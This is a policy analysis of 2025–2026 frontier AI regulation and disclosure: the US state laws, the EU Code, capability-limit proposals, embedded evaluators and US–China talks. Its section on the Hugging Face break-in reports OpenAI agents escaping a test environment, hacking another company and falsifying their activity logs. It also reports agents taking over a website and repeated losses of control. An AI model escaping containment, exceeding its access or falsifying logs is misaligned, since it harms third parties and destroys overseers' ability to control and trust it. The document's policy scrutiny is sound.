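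| Report on tests | White House: publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", with no deadline | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results no later than the model's release |
| Report incidents | White House: "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities | "shall report any critical safety incident" within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
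| Use outside auditors | White House: have outsiders as well as staff red-team models | No duty, but disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |

The deadline for test reports would have settled some of the disputes of 2025. For example, the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were late, which would probably be unlawful now if the models are above the computing threshold.

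SB 53 requires companies to publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards but, unlike the Seoul pledge, lets them decide when they would stop developing a model. They can also weaken the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it. Because the state can now fine a company for breaking its framework, companies also have a reason to promise less.

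The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) lists five companies as covered by the law (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and puts their combined market value at nearly $5.7 trillion. By the reasoning of the earlier testing example, a $1 million fine alone is unlikely to deter a breach, although a public finding that a company had broken the law might do it much more harm by damaging its reputation.

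Violations may also go undetected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers in safety roles and forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They must keep the full text for five years, but the law gives officials no authority to review what they removed.

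It is unclear which companies the law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10²⁶ operations by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. By those estimates, the law would apply only to xAI and OpenAI, not to the five companies that San Francisco Public Press lists. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

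### What California copied and what it dropped

The legislators wrote in the law's findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an "industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as asking for safety policies and model cards that most of the companies already published, "albeit inconsistently." A company can meet the law's duty to report on tests by including the required information in a system card.

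Companies also helped legislators turn industry practice into rules. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same developers, academics and campaigners contributed to the state bills and to the EU's code for AI developers. Anthropic published a model transparency law during the debates and gave technical help on SB 53.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were doing. Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53, proposed yearly outside audits, a means of fully shutting down a model, and incident reports within 72 hours. OpenAI opposed the bill, and 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at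 the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published the following June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

SB 53 initially had no audit requirement, but Wiener added one in July 2025, after the experts had recommended outside assessment. An analysis by the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) shows that it was still in the bill on 20 August. By the time the bill reached the Assembly floor in September, legislators had made several changes:

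- They removed the audits.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They limited reports of stolen or altered model weights to cases that cause death or injury.
- They restricted whistleblower protection to employees in safety roles, which left out contractors.
- They lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50, one of the few changes that made the bill stricter.

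The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill had changed "to address opposition concerns." Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which edit. The records therefore show that opposition weakened the bill, but not which company, if any, got the audits removed.

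Anthropic supported SB 53, Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that comply with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final text partly grants this request. California may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and companies can then follow that rule instead.

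Some of SB 53's requirements went beyond existing practice. Large developers must send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The duty to report incidents also went beyond the White House pledges, but it passed only with a narrow definition of an incident, which proved important in 2026.

### New York and Illinois

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the law California eventually adopted. It would have let the state fine companies up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let officials inspect most of the material that companies redacted. Companies would also have had to report a dangerous incident even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

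Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act much closer to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million.

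New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also created an office within the state's financial regulator that can write detailed rules, so New York delegates more authority than California does on Abbott and colleagues' scales. An early draft also required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement after industry fiercely opposed it.

Illinois is the exception on audits, because its law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Otherwise the law resembles California's, with the same 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. It shows that an audit requirement can pass a state legislature, but nobody will know for some time how much access the auditors will get or how frank they will be in their reports.

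| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Outside assessment | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Expected under the Code of Practice, with exceptions |

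### The European Union's law and code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the European Commission can extend them to smaller models. According to Epoch AI's estimates, about 15 more models exceed the EU threshold than California's. The Act also covers harms that the American laws leave out, such as violations of fundamental rights.

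The Act gives little detail on how to carry out these duties, so the Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance in another way. The Code is thus soft law that explains how to comply with a binding law, much like the IAEA's manual on the nuclear notification treaty.

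Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Outside evaluation was the most disputed measure in that chapter, and companies argued that the Act did not require it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework." The final Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find suitable experts.

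The Code also differs from SB 53 in who receives the information. Signatories must write safety frameworks and model reports, but they do not have to publish them in full. The Commission's AI Office sees more than the public, and the Act allows the Commission to request documents and evaluate a model itself. These are the strongest official verification powers in any of the four laws, but they do little to reassure a rival company or a government outside Europe, because neither receives the evidence.

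The Act allowed the Commission to begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so how strictly it will use them is not yet clear.

### Federal attempts to override the states

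The White House has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override them.

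Federal pressure has not removed the three state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law several months later. The pressure may have encouraged states to keep their laws similar, since the main argument for overriding them is that they create a patchwork of rules, but Hochul gave a different reason. Under its own terms, SB 53 could be displaced by a federal law.

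Federal testing of AI models is still voluntary. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the White House considered requiring a government review before the release of such models, but the order it issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but no general law requires them to take part.

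### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Supporters of incident notification worry about this kind of event, in which a powerful system acts outside its developer's control and harms another company. California's law had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state.

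The disclosures came in this order:

1. In May OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents.
2. In July, after the break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it publicly. OpenAI says it notified the organisations affected.
3. In early August 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
4. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.
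5. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation based on access that OpenAI had granted them.
6. On 16 November California sued OpenAI.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A break-in to a company's servers can be serious without meeting any of these conditions.

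The remaining category, which fits more closely, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills. The state could perhaps have argued that the incident qualified, but it would also have had to show the increase in catastrophic risk. As with the nuclear convention, the party that had the accident is the first to judge whether it was serious enough to report.

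SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a report to the state might not have informed anyone else. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the public will receive only anonymised, combined information in yearly reports that begin in January 2027. OpenAI's voluntary announcement therefore gave competitors and foreign governments more information than the legal duty would have.

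Stricter wording might have made a difference. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, though he wrote the bill and has an interest in saying so. The original RAISE Act would have fit the incident better than SB 53 because it would have required companies to report evidence of a greater risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. New York's shorter deadline does not help if an incident falls outside the definition. The EU's Code has a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but the EU's AI Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how it applies to an experimental model inside a laboratory.

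OpenAI's disclosure seems to have prompted others. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar incidents within days. But companies still chose what to reveal. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. The outside investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how it had responded.

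In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had resisted both Wiener's earlier bill and parts of this one. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a case like the Hugging Face incident but not an escape that stayed within the developer's network. OpenAI could gain from the change because it would also bind competitors, much as European chemical exporters stood to gain when a treaty extended their duties to foreign firms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

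California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, more general laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, repayment of losses, and an order against further unfair practices.

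OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

If the claim about misleading the public succeeds, it would show another way for voluntary commitments to gain legal force. A company that falsely advertises its safeguards can be sued for deception, even if no law required the safeguards. That could deter false promises, but it could also make companies more reluctant to publish commitments at all.

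### The first binding treaty on AI

Governments have also written a treaty on AI, but it does little to make these disclosures compulsory. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

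Voluntary principles, including the OECD's, came first. A Council of Europe committee reviewed such texts in 2020 and recommended a binding treaty to complement them. In a later consultation, some companies and technical experts argued that self-regulation might be enough, but most participants supported binding rules.

The negotiators accepted vague duties in order to attract more countries. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) attributes this partly to domestic laws. EU officials knew that compliance with their AI Act would satisfy the treaty, so they lost little by accepting a weaker text. American officials had no comparable law from Congress and did not want to commit to rules before Congress acted. They pressed for a treaty that regulated only government use of AI.

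The treaty's final text exempts national security and leaves most private activity outside its binding rules. These exemptions cover much of what rivals want to know about each other, including how armed forces test AI and what companies' most advanced models can do. China took no part in the negotiations. On Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation and precision, the treaty would be legally binding but not very precise, whereas SB 53 sets exact deadlines for a few companies.

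The United States, Britain and the EU signed the convention on the first day, but signing does not make it binding. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Hoxtell expects the convention's value to depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it and on how governments apply its principles at home.

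## Capability disclosure among AI companies

None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a company to show its rivals how capable its unreleased models are. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began doing so voluntarily. OpenAI went first, on 22 November, when its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported a measurement called perplexity for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, including an unreleased one. The paper acknowledged that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but said the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

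Pachocki also proposed "common limits" on development. Companies would promise not to pass a certain level of perplexity, or of other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, presented the idea as a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

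Publishing the figures was a confidence-building measure, whereas the limits would be closer to arms control. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### How perplexity works

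A language model generates text by estimating the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To test it, developers take text that was not in its training data and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign and average the results. This average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower value means better predictions.

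Suppose the test text has four tokens, and model A gives the correct ones probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. Model B gives all four a probability of 50 per cent, so its average loss is 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, or 2.8 for A and 2 for B. B's perplexity is the same as that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

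OpenAI's figures are in a similar range because it tested its models on computer code, which is fairly predictable. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76, and would be about 50 per cent at 0.69.

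Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this measure has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also captures improvements in training methods, which a threshold for computing power misses. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. California's threshold is also 10²⁶ operations, so the disclosure adds to the doubt about whether SB 53 applies to Anthropic.

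### How a company could look weaker than it is

Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan's first objection is that the loss reflects none of the progress from reinforcement learning. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal capability index and appear in Lorica's article and in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

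| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own figures support this objection. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

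The second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. According to Kaplan, a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, suppose companies agree to keep the loss at or above 0.75. Model B, at 0.69, breaks this limit. Its developer then makes it less confident, so that it gives each correct token a probability of 40 per cent instead of 50 but still ranks that token first. The loss rises to 0.92, and the model now appears to be about as strong as GPT-4. If it always picks the most likely token, it writes exactly the same text as before. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could detect the change by restoring its confidence and measuring the loss again, but a rival who saw only the published figure could not.

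A model's average loss per token also depends on how its developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 80. If the developer splits the passage into 110 tokens, the average is 0.73, which breaks the limit. If the developer splits it into 100 longer tokens, the average is 0.80, which doesn't break the limit, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

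Companies could correct for differences in how their models split text into tokens by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI took its text from its own codebase, which outsiders cannot see. If it published the text, copies might end up in the training data of later models and make their scores unreliable.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

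Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had also written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than this exchange might suggest. Agreeing on the other measurements will probably be harder, because each company uses its own tests and combines them in its own way.

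### What the figures told competitors

The main news in OpenAI's figures was that log-perplexity had begun to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old pace and less than six months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured log-perplexity, and OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

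Anthropic's figures revealed three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Competitors therefore learned that both companies were improving quickly and held stronger models in reserve. They could not tell who was ahead, because the two companies' losses are not directly comparable. In the models of racing described earlier, public information about capabilities calms rivals mainly by showing some of them that they are far apart, and these figures did not show that.

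Anthropic answered within two weeks, so the exchange was at least reciprocal. But publishing a low loss also advertises a company's strength to customers and investors, so it reveals little about the company's intentions. A pause reveals more. OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. That claim would reassure rivals more if an independent party had confirmed it.

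### Assessors inside the companies

A company can let an outsider examine its work and report only the conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He described this as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

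METR staff were already working at Anthropic by then, and in October the company announced that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore gave six METR staff access to internal tools, along with company equipment and office space. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, but with less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

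| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so one assessor's blind spot matters less, but an agreed scope can exclude the most awkward subjects. The right to request delays could matter as much as the right to redact because, by Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, a report published months late may do little to deter cheating.

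METR now works inside both companies. In principle, it could test their models on the same private text and announce only whether each was within an agreed limit. This would avoid the problem with tokens and make false figures easier to detect, but each company would have to trust METR not to pass its secrets to the other. METR says in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

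Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is funded by donations rather than fees, which removes one conflict of interest but not these ties. METR also lacks the authority of government bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot send away. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep their current assessors.

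In May, METR (2026) publicly criticised Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### METR's report on Anthropic's research

In its most detailed work inside Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to this work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

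METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that estimate, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

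Readers cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence, saying that it could help competitors. METR says it could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, report that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

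Redaction had been a much smaller problem earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger of AI agents acting without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The difference fits Coe and Vaynman's argument about transparency and security. A company can describe its safeguards without helping competitors much, but explaining why its research is going faster might show them how to speed up their own.

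The strongest case for embedded assessors comes from a smaller discrepancy that METR found in the same period. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made the threshold seem further away than it was, and only someone who had seen both versions could have told readers this.

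METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but Anthropic did not say so.

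The assessment did more to correct the public record than to calm rivals. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That news gave competitors a reason to hurry, and they had no agreed limit against which to judge it.

### The Frontier Model Forum and antitrust law

Companies can also share information privately with each other. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about flaws that could defeat their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This made their White House promise to "work toward" sharing such information somewhat more concrete. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

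The Frontier Model Forum publishes more about methods than about results. One of its technical reports describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model contributes. Common methods make companies' results easier to compare, and sharing methods reveals less than sharing results.

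In Ding's model, competitors never learn of a confidential warning, but the Forum's members are both defenders and competitors. A company that tells them about a dangerous capability helps them prepare for it, but also reveals that the capability is achievable.

Competitors that cooperate on safety may break US antitrust law, which forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing information about a software flaw is unlikely to restrain trade in this way, and federal regulators said the same in 2014 about properly designed exchanges of information on cyber threats. An agreement to limit capability is riskier because AI companies compete largely on how capable their models are. Customers could argue that the companies had agreed to deny them a better product.

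On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A company may decide by itself to slow down, so the subscribers will have to show that the leaders agreed and did not merely say similar things. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

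Good intentions may not be an adequate defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on price. The engineers said that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous designs, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to limit their models because racing is dangerous would make a similar argument.

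A broad antitrust exemption could protect harmful cooperation. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the two sides settled without a trial. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about AI in November 2026, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety information companies may exchange, but their guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

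Kaplan's article describes a scheme that might avoid some of this risk, in which companies would "individually" use the loss measure and adopt the common limits. But a company can also abandon a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training.

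## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, but neither has published a definition of an incident. The two governments have promised each other much less than the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which exchanged figures on their models' capabilities in late 2026.

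### From Geneva to the White House

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Joe Biden left office. Biden and Xi Jinping did agree in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Neither government had to disclose anything about its nuclear command systems, so neither could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

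Talks on AI resumed under Donald Trump, who visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries.

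China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) says that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during these trade talks, led by He and Bessent. The delegations in Geneva had come from the White House National Security Council, the State Department and China's foreign ministry. Trade negotiators meet often, so AI now has a regular place on an agenda, but a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

A near miss involving a Chinese cargo ship may have made the channel seem more urgent. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used an AI chatbot to process intelligence on the ship. The chatbot generated a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report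 and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent's announcement. But the governments had been planning September talks on AI since at least July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), so the CNN story cannot explain why the talks happened. It might help to explain why they covered alerts, though neither government has said so.

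### Two versions of one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
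| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference is probably just branding. Still, an official reluctant to use the channel could argue that it doesn't cover an incident such as a chatbot misreading a cargo manifest, which clearly involves AI but hardly a superintelligence.

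China's account of the presidents' meeting, which Lonergan quotes, went further than the text on the channel. It said the countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control." The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. An alert channel suited both presidents because it restricts neither country's models.

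The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not say which channel they should use to report a military AI system's failure.

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would share methods rather than results. He also expected talks on keeping humans in command of the technology. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

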